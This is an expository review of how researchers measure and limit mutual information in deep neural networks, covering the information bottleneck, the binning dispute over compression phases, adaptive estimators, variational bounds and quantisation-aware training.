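# Measuring and limiting information in deep networks: quantisation, added noise, variational bounds and adversarial bounds

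## Mutual information and why it fails for an ordinary network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function, the activation function, to each sum. Training adjusts the weights so that the last layer gives the right label Y for an input X, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. The layers before the last one are called hidden layers. The numbers a hidden layer produces for a given input are its activations, and together they form that layer's representation T of the input.

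Most of what is in a photograph has no bearing on its label, and researchers want to measure how much of this irrelevant detail remains in T. Some want to know why networks that could memorise their training examples usually do well on new ones, and they suspect that discarding irrelevant detail is part of the answer. Others want to make a network discard detail on purpose, to improve its predictions or its resistance to inputs altered to fool it. Both groups need a measure of how much T reveals about X, and information theory provides one, the mutual information between X and T. In an ordinary network, however, this quantity is usually either infinite or a constant that depends only on the dataset, so training does not change it. The methods in this field differ mainly in how they get round this problem.

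### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniform draw from 4,096 inputs has 12 bits, because 4,096 is 2¹². (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats; 1 nat is 1.44 bits.) The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows T. Mutual information is the difference that knowing T makes:

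I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) = H(T) − H(T|X)

It has a second definition, which the later methods rely on. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p ‖ q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode draws from p with a code designed for q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution of X and T from the distribution they would have if they were independent, D(p(x,t) ‖ p(x)p(t)).

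If X is one of four equally likely photographs, two of cats and two of dogs, then H(X) is 2 bits. A neuron's output T is 0 for the cats and 1 for the dogs. Each output leaves two equally likely photographs, so H(X|T) is 1 bit and I(X;T) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The divergence gives the same answer. Four combinations of photograph and output occur, each with probability 1/4, whereas independence would give each of them 1/8. The ratio is always 2, and log₂ 2 is 1. The output also determines the label Y, so I(T;Y) equals H(Y), which is 1 bit.

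Now add a second stage that copies the neuron's output but flips it one time in ten. Call the result T′. A 90/10 choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so I(X;T′) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. That drop is an instance of the data processing inequality: a quantity computed from T alone, with or without added randomness, cannot carry more information about X than T does. For a network whose successive layers have representations T₁, T₂ and so on, this gives

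I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …  and  I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂) ≥ …

If a layer's computation can be undone, the data processing inequality holds in both directions, so mutual information stays the same however the layer rearranges the activations.

Estimates of mutual information can violate these inequalities, although the true values always obey them. Geiger (2020) explained in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* why this happens when each layer's activations are rounded before counting, a common practice. The second layer is a function of the first, but the rounded second layer is not a function of the rounded first, so the argument behind the inequality no longer applies. Geiger cites a network in which a hidden layer of two neurons had a lower estimate than the twelve-neuron layer after it throughout training. The later layer's estimate was higher because twelve neurons offer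 more combinations of rounded values for the data points to spread over, not because information had reappeared.

### The information bottleneck and its two uses

A network can make I(X;T) zero by outputting the same number for every input, but researchers want a T that keeps the information that predicts Y and little else. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) named this aim and formalised it as minimising I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where β sets the weight on keeping information about Y. The paper uses speech as its example. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound recording, so a coder that only has to preserve the words can discard almost all of the signal.

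Work on training networks usually moves the weight to the other term, as Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) did in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*:

objective = prediction loss + β · I(X;T)

Large β now means strong compression, the reverse of the 1999 convention, but the two forms have the same aim. I(T;Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y|T), and H(Y) depends only on the data. The usual prediction loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, and it can never fall below H(Y|T). Lowering the loss therefore raises the amount of label information that T is guaranteed to hold.

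At β = 0 this is ordinary training. Once β reaches 1, a constant T is optimal. The data processing inequality makes I(X;T) at least as large as I(T;Y), so the penalty is at least as large as the gain. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei, 2019) gives the same argument in the older notation. Useful values of β lie between 0 and 1. In the four-photograph example, any such β favours the neuron that outputs only cat or dog (1 bit about X, 1 bit about Y) over a neuron with a separate output for each photograph (2 bits about X, still 1 bit about Y).

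Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei sort the work on deep networks into two kinds. One kind uses the bottleneck to analyse networks trained in the normal way, mainly with the information plane, a chart of I(X;T) against I(T;Y) on which each layer traces a path during training. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported from such charts that layers first gain information about the label and then go through a compression phase, in which I(X;T) falls. The other kind adds I(X;T) to the training objective as a penalty. In an ordinary network, I(X;T) is unsuitable for either use. A measurement has to be accurate, and a penalty has to have a useful gradient. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the objective, so a term that does not respond to small changes in the weights has no effect on training.

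### Continuous inputs give an infinite value

An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always yields the same activations. Suppose X is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one neuron computes T = tanh(wX), where the weight w is not zero. Because tanh always rises, different values of X give different values of T. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,024 equal pieces, the exact value of T determines which piece X came from, so T carries at least 10 bits about X. With about a million pieces, it carries at least 20. The number of pieces has no limit, so the mutual information I(X;T) is infinite.

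The size of w does not affect this. At w = 0.000001, all the activations lie within a millionth of zero, and a realistic instrument would record them as one value. The information is still infinite, because the definition counts differences between activations however small they are.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that I(X;T) is infinite in every hidden layer of a deep network for almost every choice of weights, under two conditions. "Almost every" means that the exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The first condition is that the input has a continuous distribution over at least part of its range. The second is that the activation function either has a strictly positive, continuous slope or stretches and shrinks distances only within fixed limits. Tanh,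 the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU all qualify. Unlike earlier arguments, the theorem does not assume that T is continuously distributed, an assumption that fails, for instance, in a layer with more neurons than the input has dimensions.

I(X;T) can be infinite even when the layer discards part of its input. If X consists of two independent continuous numbers and T copies only the first, T contains no information about the second, but I(X;T) is still infinite. It would also be infinite if T copied both, so mutual information cannot distinguish these two layers.

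The prediction term is finite, since I(T;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), but the compression term is infinite almost everywhere, so training has nothing to minimise. The infinite value is just as much a problem for measurement. Amjad and Geiger object to the common description of I(X;T) as hard to compute, because the theorem already gives its correct value, infinity. They argue that a finite estimate from data reveals more about the estimator and the dataset than about the network.

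### A finite dataset gives a constant

Real images are discrete, so the mutual information is finite. A greyscale image of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each has an entropy of at most 6,272 bits. In practice, researchers work with a finite dataset and treat each of its N examples as equally likely, which makes H(X) equal to log₂ N.

Mutual information fails as a measure on a finite dataset because a network with random weights almost surely gives every input a different activation. A neuron with weights w gives two different inputs, x and x′, the same value only if w·x = w·x′, or equivalently w·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice of weight space with zero volume. A dataset of 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million pairs, and their slices together still have zero volume. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore lie on none of them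 with probability one. A strictly increasing activation function keeps distinct sums distinct, so the same argument applies to each later layer.

Every input therefore gets its own activation vector, so T determines X, H(X|T) is zero, and I(X;T) = H(X) = log₂ N. For 4,096 inputs that is 12 bits, or the 8.3 nats given in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019). I(X;T) has this value in every layer throughout training, and I(T;Y) likewise stays at I(X;Y). If an information plane showed the true values, every such layer would stay at the same point. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the movements in the published charts of deterministic networks with such activations must come from how the researchers estimated mutual information.

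Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative sum, can map several inputs to exactly the same activations. I(X;T) can therefore drop below log₂ N, but only in jumps. Amjad and Geiger illustrated this with a function of one variable, built from two ReLU units, that is flat, then rises, then is flat again. As they slid the rising part along the input range, I(X;T) stayed constant until a data point crossed a corner, then jumped to another value. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from the penalty.

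The same holds for large language models, even though many of their components merge different inputs in isolation, such as the normalisation steps and the attention mechanism, which averages over many positions in a text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the whole model gives each prompt its own vector at the last position, with probability one. Their proof extends the argument about slices. For a fixed pair of prompts, the squared distance between the two final vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it is extremely smooth, without kinks. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set without volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore avoid the set where the distance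 is zero, with probability one. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region that has volume onto a set that has none, so training preserves the property.

Computers round their numbers, so the theorem alone does not show whether inputs stay distinct in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took 100,000 prompts and compared their final-position vectors, about 5 billion pairs, across the layers of models such as GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. No two vectors were alike. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair in the first layer was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for a collision. Storing the weights at 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either, which makes sense because this only gives the model slightly different weights. Inputs would merge only if the activations themselves were rounded. For a uniform draw from those prompts, I(X;T) is 16.6 bits in all of these layers. The group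 also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

### A network that cannot lose information

So far the value has been constant for almost all weights, but in a reversible network it is constant for all of them. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes an image classifier whose input can be recovered exactly from any layer before the final averaging and classification step. Each block splits the activations into two halves, a and b. It passes b on unchanged, apart from a reshuffling of positions, and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions, the small sliding filters common in image networks. Since b survives, F(b) can be recomputed and subtracted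 to recover a. F need not be invertible and its weights can take any values, so training cannot make these layers discard information about the input.

The network classifies well even though it loses no information about its input. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the version with 29 million weights ranked the wrong category first for 26.7% of images, compared with 24.7% for ResNet, a conventional network with 26 million weights. A larger lossless version matched ResNet's 24.7% but needed 181 million weights. Good classification therefore does not require compression in the sense of a lower I(X;T).

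Jacobsen and colleagues found that in deeper layers of such a network, images of the same class draw together and the classes become easier to separate. Mutual information does not capture this change because invertible rearrangement leaves it the same. If a neuron gives the two cats the values 0.1 and 0.2 and the two dogs 0.8 and 0.9, a single threshold at 0.5 sorts them. If the cats instead get 0.1 and 0.8 and the dogs 0.2 and 0.9, no single threshold works. In both cases, the neuron carries 2 bits about X and 1 bit about Y. Amjad and Geiger built examples of this kind to show that the bottleneck objective would be a poor guide even if it were finite and smooth, because it does not reward representations for being classifiable by a simple rule or for tolerating noise in the input.

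One alternative to mutual information is to measure how much of the input a limited decoder can recover from T. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) did this for nine ImageNet classifiers. For each convolutional layer, it fitted a linear map from the layer's output back to the patch of the layer's input that produced it, then scored the share of the input's variance that the map recovered. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the first scored close to 1.0 in seven of the nine networks, while the last scored only 0.1 to 0.4. The score is finite and depends on the weights, so it avoids both failures of mutual information, but it also depends on the decoder. Larger decoders recovered more wherever the layer was a real bottleneck, so the paper treats the score as a lower limit on what is recoverable, not as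 an estimate of mutual information.

### Repairs, and the direction of a bound

Researchers who want to keep using mutual information have to change the activations or replace the exact quantity with a computable bound. They can round the activations to a few levels, so that T takes finitely many values and different inputs can share one. They can also add random noise to the activations, so that T no longer determines X and inputs with nearby activations become hard to tell apart. A bound can be variational, which substitutes a chosen or learned distribution for an unknown one, or adversarial, which trains a second network to find as much information as it can. These methods are often combined. A variational bound on I(X;T), for instance, is infinite, like I(X;T) itself, unless the network also has noise. Each method has its own scale, such as the width of the rounding steps or the noise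 level σ, and the result depends on it. Geiger concludes that information planes from different estimators are not comparable, even though their axes have the same labels.

An upper bound suits a quantity that training should reduce, because pushing the bound down to 5 bits guarantees that the true value is at most 5 bits. For a quantity that training should increase, a lower bound guarantees that the true value is at least as high as the bound. The bottleneck objective needs one bound of each kind, and both follow from the fact that a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative.

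The upper bound comes from writing I(X;T) as the average over inputs of D(p(t|x) ‖ p(t)), where p(t|x) is the noisy distribution of activations for one input and p(t) is their overall distribution. It is easy to compute p(t|x) when the designer has chosen the noise, but p(t) mixes over all possible inputs and usually can't be computed. Replacing p(t) with any convenient distribution r(t) raises the average by exactly D(p(t) ‖ r(t)), which is never negative, so the result is an upper bound. In the example of the neuron with a one-in-ten flip, the outputs 0 and 1 are equally common. If r gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the bound is 0.66 bits. The true value is 0.53 bits, and the difference of 0.13 is the divergence between the true frequencies and r. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces this bound to David Barber and Felix Agakov in 2003 and notes that it is commonly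 used to limit how much information a noisy representation can carry.

The lower bound on I(T;Y) uses a decoder q(y|t), a network that predicts the label from T. I(T;Y) is at least H(Y) minus the decoder's cross-entropy loss. In the same example, if the decoder always gives 80% to the label that T′ indicates, although T′ is right 90% of the time, the bound is 0.48 bits, below the true value of 0.53. A better decoder gives a tighter bound.

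Minimising a lower bound on mutual information does not guarantee that the information itself falls. Suppose T holds 10 bits about X, and a weak decoder recovers 3 of them. Training can bring this lower bound to zero either by removing information or by rearranging the activations so that this decoder can no longer read them. The second may well be easier, and it leaves all 10 bits in place. For this reason, *CLUB* (2020) aims to construct an upper bound for minimisation. Adversarial methods do minimise the information that a second network can find, and they depend on continued training of that network to keep the gap between this estimate and the true value small. Lower bounds are also weak when the true value is large, because a finite sample can certify only a limited number of bits.

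## Quantising a network after training: the binning experiments

The simplest way to get a finite number that changes during training is to round the activations before measuring them. In binning, or post-training quantisation, a researcher divides the range of a neuron's activations into intervals, called bins, and replaces each activation with the number of its bin. The network still trains and predicts with the exact values, and only the measurement uses the rounded ones. Information planes made this way started the argument over whether networks compress their inputs.

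### The experiment of 2017

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used a network small enough to measure completely. Its inputs are strings of 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible patterns split evenly into two classes. It has five hidden layers, of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, and two outputs. The hidden neurons use tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins.

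The measurement works by counting. At some point in training, all 4,096 patterns go through the network, and each neuron's activation becomes a bin number. A layer of five neurons gives a list of five bin numbers for each pattern, and patterns with the same list count as indistinguishable. Call this rounded representation B(T). The input fixes the list, so H(B(T)|X) is zero, and

I(X;B(T)) = H(B(T)) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

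where p(b) is the share of patterns that have the list b. If the patterns fall evenly into 16 lists, the estimate is 4 bits. If every pattern has a list of its own, the estimate is 12 bits. The information about the label is H(B(T)) − H(B(T)|Y), and the last term comes from the same count made within each class. Because the counts cover every possible input, there is no sampling error here. Any doubt about the result concerns the rounding.

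Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged these estimates over 50 training runs and saw two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a much longer compression phase, the estimate of I(X;T) fell. They concluded that compression is why deep networks generalise, that is, why they also classify new inputs correctly.

They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, the batches give similar gradients, so the average gradient is large compared with its variation from batch to batch. Later, the variation dominates, and the weights wander like a diffusing particle. On their account, this diffusion removes the detail in each layer that is not needed to predict the labels.

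### The same network with ReLU

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so they trained the network first, found the largest activation that occurred at any point in training, and divided the range up to that value into 100 equal bins. The estimate of I(X;T) now rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, with no compression phase, yet the network generalised well.

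They explained the difference with a single neuron. Let X follow a standard normal distribution and let the neuron compute tanh(wX), with its output sorted into 30 equal bins. At w = 0.1 most activations are close to zero and occupy only the middle bins, so the estimated mutual information between X and the output is about 2.6 bits. At w = 1 the activations cover the whole range almost evenly, and the estimate is 4.9 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 30. At w = 10 it falls to 2.0 bits because most activations are in the two outermost bins, and at w = 100 it is about 1.2 bits. As w grows further, the estimate approaches 1 bit, because the bins preserve only the sign of X. The true mutual information is infinite at all these weights.

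With ReLU, half of the inputs give exactly zero whatever the weight w. The outputs for the other half spread over more fixed-width bins as w grows. Once w is large, each doubling of w adds about half a bit to the estimate, which has no upper limit.

Weights usually start small and grow. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with small weights can compute only a nearly linear function, and it has to enlarge its weights to learn anything more complicated. That growth pushes the activations towards −1 and 1, as histograms of the trained networks confirmed. In this account, the compression phase is the part of training when tanh neurons saturate and their activations fall into the bins near the ends of the range.

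If the placement of the bins caused the compression, moving them should remove it, and it did. Saxe and colleagues spaced the bin edges evenly along the neuron's input, before the tanh, which crowds the bins together near outputs of −1 and 1. The same tanh network, trained the same way, no longer compressed in most layers. They also binned at full machine precision, with roughly 2³² possible values per neuron instead of 30. Most layers stayed at 12 bits, the constant value that theory gives for 4,096 distinct inputs. Only the smallest and highest layers fell below it, near the very end of training, when tanh had saturated so strongly that the computer stored different activations as the same number. Those layers did lose information, but much less and much later than in the 30-bin chart.

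The group also tested whether compression causes good generalisation. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data still compressed, although it overfitted modestly, doing worse on new inputs than on its training examples. Linear networks, whose neurons apply no activation function, generalised well without compressing. To test the role of randomness, the group replaced stochastic gradient descent with updates computed from the whole training set, which are not random, and the tanh networks compressed just as robustly. The shift from consistent to noisy gradients also appeared in ReLU networks, which did not compress. This is strong evidence against the proposed mechanism, at least for networks of this size.

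A network may still discard information its task does not need. In a further experiment, Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 inputs that determined the answer and 70 that were irrelevant. They assumed Gaussian noise on the activations, which gives an exact formula for the information in a linear network. Information about the irrelevant inputs first grew and then fell, while total information about the input showed no compression. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a later phase. Measuring only total information can therefore miss the forgetting that the bottleneck theory describes.

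Saxe and colleagues' most general objection is that the estimate can differ between networks that behave identically. Suppose a linear neuron computes wX and the output multiplies the result by v. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 changes no prediction, but the activations now cover ten times as many bins, and with fine bins the estimate rises by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Saxe and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with added noise instead of bins. Exact mutual information would not change, since the rescaling is reversible. Binning loses this invariance, which was one of the main reasons for using mutual information to compare networks.

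### The dispute over estimators

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded publicly on the review site OpenReview while the conference was still reviewing the reply. The two accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information correctly and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases.

Saxe and colleagues responded with two other estimators. Kernel density estimation treats each activation vector as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud, which amounts to adding noise of a chosen variance σ², and bounds the information from the distances between the centres. With σ² = 0.1, it showed compression for tanh, though less than binning had, and none for ReLU. The second method, from Kraskov and colleagues, estimates entropy from the distance between each point and its nearest neighbours. It also showed compression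 in several tanh layers and none in the ReLU layers. Saxe and colleagues then tested softsign, which saturates at both ends but more slowly than tanh, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Softsign compressed modestly and softplus did not compress. The pattern was the same in a larger network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits.

Agreement among three estimators makes a programming or sampling error unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the networks themselves, because all three estimators depend on distances between activations, and saturation shortens those distances whichever estimator is used. However, Noshad and colleagues found both phases in the ReLU case using EDGE, an estimator based on dependency graphs that they proposed in 2019.

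Geiger tabulated 20 such studies in 2020. Six reported compression, five reported none, and nine had inconsistent results. Geiger found the evidence that compression in the information plane causes good generalisation less convincing than the evidence against this. One of the five studies that reported no compression, by Shwartz-Ziv and Alexander Alemi, examined infinite collections of infinitely wide networks. Many information quantities can be calculated or bounded for such collections, and Shwartz Ziv (2022) uses them to study how compression, generalisation and sample size are related.

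### Thirty, 100 and 256 bins

The original experiment used 30 bins and the reply used 100, so the two charts differ in number of bins as well as activation function. To separate the two changes, Lorenzen and colleagues measured both kinds of network with 30, 100 and 256 bins.

There is a ceiling on what any such measurement can return. A layer of d neurons with m bins each has mᵈ possible lists of bin numbers, so

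I(X;B(T)) = H(B(T)) ≤ d · log₂ m

The estimate also cannot exceed 12 bits, because there are only 4,096 patterns. For the three-neuron layer with 30 bins, the number of possible lists sets a limit of 14.7 bits, so the 12-bit limit applies. The output layer's two values are probabilities that sum to 1, so only one is free, and the limit is 4.9 bits with 30 bins, 6.6 with 100 and 8 with 256. The number of possible lists hardly matters as a limit in the wider layers. Ten neurons with 30 bins have about 590 trillion possible lists, and the estimate depends on how many of them the 4,096 patterns occupy. In both narrow and wide layers, coarser bins merge more patterns and lower the estimate.

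In the tanh network, 30 bins reproduced the 2017 result, with both phases clear in each layer. Using more bins raised every layer's estimates, and the phases remained visible in the layers whose curves could still be told apart. The compression therefore did not require exactly 30 bins, although its size depended on the bins.

With 100 bins, the ReLU network showed no compression phase, as Saxe and colleagues had found. With 30 bins, the estimated label information fell from one layer to the next and then rose again. This violates the data processing inequality and can only come from the rounding.

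*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) reports that the largest activation in a ReLU network can differ a hundredfold between layers and between moments in training. This suggests how a later layer can appear to contain more information about the label than an earlier one. Suppose activations in the last hidden layer reach 30 and the bins are 1 wide. An earlier layer whose activations stay below 0.5 then falls entirely into the lowest bin, so its estimated information about both the input and the label is zero. The next layer is computed entirely from that one, but its larger activations cover many bins, so it appears to contain information about the label.

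### Bins that follow the activations

Chelombiev and colleagues concluded that one fixed set of bins cannot suit every layer throughout training. They therefore set the bin boundaries separately for each layer and each epoch (a full pass through the training data), so that every bin held the same number of distinct activation values. They applied the same idea to kernel density estimation by scaling the noise to the largest activation in the layer. They kept the 2017 task and hidden layers and trained 50 networks for each activation function.

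Some ReLU networks now compressed, but the result depended on the random initial weights. One network compressed first and then fitted, another only fitted, and in a third the estimates for the hidden layers hardly moved. The average over 50 networks was nearly flat. Tanh networks still compressed most. Networks with ELU, Swish or centred softplus also compressed, although none of these functions saturates at both ends, so such saturation is not necessary for compression in this measure.

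They also trained ReLU networks with L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights to reduce overfitting. These networks compressed strongly late in training, and their layers converged to one point in the information plane. The bins scale with the activations, so shrinking all the activations uniformly would not lower the estimate. The penalty must therefore have changed how the activations were arranged. Across individual networks, accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

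The adaptive method solves the problem of mismatched scales, but it does not recover a true value. Chelombiev and colleagues write that ordinary binning consistently underestimates compression. But for a tanh network on these 4,096 patterns, the exact mutual information is 12 bits throughout training, so there is no compression to underestimate. The researchers acknowledge that they did not derive their methods rigorously, and the adaptive method still requires choosing the number of bins, whether all neurons in a layer share the same boundaries, and how to treat repeated values.

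These choices determine what the measure can detect. In a layer with a single neuron and 4,096 distinct activations, m bins with equal counts give log₂ m bits whatever the weights are. The estimate for the saturating neuron, which fell from 4.9 to 2.0 to 1.2 bits, would instead stay constant, at least until the computer could no longer distinguish the saturated values. In wider layers this adaptive estimate can change, but only because the neurons' bin numbers combine differently or some activations become exactly equal.

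### Larger networks and other tasks

The 2017 task has few enough inputs to count them all. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) moved to ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with 20 to 110 layers, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They propose replacing I(X;T) with a term that penalises information that single input features, or all the features but one, carry about the correct predictions. They chose binning because slower estimators would be impractical to run at every epoch and they wanted relative trends, not exact values.

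With 30 bins and 5,000 training images, the new measure showed compression at all four ResNet depths tested, whereas the standard measure, applied to the ten output values, showed little or none. With kernel density estimation, neither measure produced an interpretable path. The paths were also uninterpretable with a third estimator, which transforms each variable to a Gaussian shape before computing the information, so the evidence for compression in these ResNets comes from binning alone.

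The disagreement also affects the older question of whether compression depends on the activation function. In a comparison of tanh, ReLU and three others, the standard measure compressed only for tanh under binning, for none of the five under kernel density estimation, and frequently under the Gaussian method. Westphal and colleagues read the kernel density results as strong validation of their own measure. That is fair for the small networks, where their measure compressed under both methods, but not for the ResNets.

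The size of the grid is a likely problem. Ten output values with 30 bins each give about 590 trillion possible combinations, and there are only 5,000 images. If nearly every image gets its own combination, the entropy of the binned outputs stays near log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits, and depends more on the number of images than on the network. The new measure needs even larger grids because its features are 50 components extracted from each image.

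Rounding also caused difficulty in a much smaller study by a team of three during a research sprint on AI alignment. They wanted to know whether two networks that compute the same function do so in the same way, and hoped to find out by measuring the information shared between layers. They trained networks on two functions of five binary digits. The simple function returned the first digit, while the complex one returned a random bit, fixed in advance for each of the 32 sequences, so a network could only memorise it. The team expected networks trained on the complex function to keep more of the input and to resemble one another more.

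To compute entropies, the team treated two activation vectors as equal if their average absolute difference per neuron was below 0.00001. For two layers, they divided the mutual information by the total information in both, which gives 1 when each layer determines the other. The simple networks seemed able to discard more of the input, because the lowest information values were higher for the complex function. But the team found the graphs hard to interpret and concluded that the results cast more doubt on their experiment than on the theory. They had not decided beforehand what result would change their minds, and one participant regretted how arbitrarily they had chosen the numerical thresholds. The tolerance acts like a bin width, so the outcome could depend on it even with only 32 inputs.

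### What the binned number measures

A binned estimate describes how the activations are spread out at the scale of the bins. Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points from four equally common classes, represented by two neurons whose activations are binned on a square grid. The network and its activations stay the same while the cell size changes. If each class forms a tight cluster inside its own cell, the estimate of I(X;T) is 2 bits, which is the entropy of the label. If the cells are so large that nearly all the points fall into one, the estimates of I(X;T) and of the information about the label are both close to zero. If the cells are so small that each point has its own, the estimate of I(X;T) is 9 bits and the label estimate is 2 bits.

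Enlarging the cells has the same effect as shrinking all the activations towards zero by a constant factor. An estimate can fall either because all the activations shrink or because points of the same class cluster together. Only clustering makes the classes easier to separate, but the two look alike in the information plane. A saturating tanh neuron, for example, clusters its activations near −1 and 1. Geiger argues that information planes remain useful if researchers interpret them as pictures of this geometry and state the bin width. In 2019, Goldfeld and colleagues had already given this interpretation a mathematical basis for networks with noise.

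The geometric reading is also practical only with a narrow layer or a coarse grid. In the wide layers of an image network, almost every data point falls into its own cell even with large bins, so the estimate stays near log₂ N throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the representations in such networks tend to cluster as training proceeds, but the clustering does not appear in the information plane because there are so many neurons.

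## Quantising a network during training: exact entropies and too few samples

In quantisation-aware training, the network computes with rounded activations, so researchers measure the same representation that produces its predictions. Binning after training instead measures rounded activations that the network never uses. Engineers developed quantisation-aware training to run networks on cheap hardware, and researchers later adopted it to settle the dispute over compression. It removes the measurement error of binning but leaves a sampling problem, because a layer of rounded activations can have far more possible states than any dataset has examples.

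### How a network trains with rounded activations

The standard recipe comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. They wanted image classifiers to run on phones with 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Rounding a finished network worked well enough for large models but cost small ones a lot of accuracy, so they simulated the rounding during training. The network clips the activations of a layer to a range from a to c and moves each one to the nearest of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, where b is the number of bits:

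s = (c − a) / (2ᵇ − 1)  and  Q(t) = a + s · round((t − a)/s)

With 2 bits and a range from 0 to 1.5, the levels are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. An activation of 0.62 becomes 0.5 before it reaches the next layer. With 8 bits there are 256 levels.

Rounding blocks the gradient. If a small change in a weight moves an activation from 0.62 to 0.63, the rounded output is still 0.5, so the derivative is zero. At the thresholds between levels, the derivative does not exist. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, the straight-through estimator. It rounds in the forward pass but computes gradients in the backward pass as if rounding left the number unchanged, except that activations outside the clipping range get a gradient of zero. Training also keeps a full-precision copy of the weights, in which small updates add up until an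 activation crosses to the next level.

Engineers now use the method on large language models, mostly to recover the accuracy that rounding a finished model loses at 4 bits or fewer. Much of this work rounds only the weights, which does not limit the information in T, because different inputs merge only if the activations are rounded.

### Why the information equals the entropy

A layer of d neurons with b bits each has at most 2ᵇᵈ possible states, so I(X;T) is finite. As with binned activations, the input fixes the state, which gives

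I(X;T) = H(T) ≤ b · d bits

Here, however, T is the network's own representation. Each layer computes its output from the rounded output of the layer before, so the data processing inequality holds for the measured values and a later layer cannot appear to regain information. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, whose binning comparison the previous section covered, reset each layer's quantisation range every epoch to run from its smallest to its largest activation. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten therefore leaves its quantised states and H(T) unchanged, whereas with fixed bins it would change the estimate.

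The number of bits is still a free choice, and a 4-bit and an 8-bit network are different networks, each with its own exact entropy. Quantisation also doesn't make the entropy any more usable as a penalty, because the entropy changes only when an input moves from one state to another. Lorenzen and colleagues used it only as a measurement.

### Compression in 8-bit networks

Lorenzen and colleagues trained the network from the 2017 experiment with 8-bit activations on the same 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits. They trained each version for 8,000 epochs and averaged the results of 50 repetitions, replacing the rare ReLU networks in which a whole layer got stuck at zero. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary networks.

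In the tanh network, the output layer had clear fitting and compression phases. The last hidden layer, with three neurons, also compressed, although a small early compression interrupted its fitting phase. Information in the other hidden layers stayed high and almost constant throughout training. In the ReLU network, only the output layer compressed. The hidden layers gained information, and the last one gained a little more after about 1,800 epochs.

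Both charts closely resembled those from binning an ordinary network with 256 bins, so at equal resolution it made little difference on this task whether the rounding happened inside the network or afterwards. The 2017 chart showed compression in every tanh layer, but with finer bins only the last of these layers still showed it.

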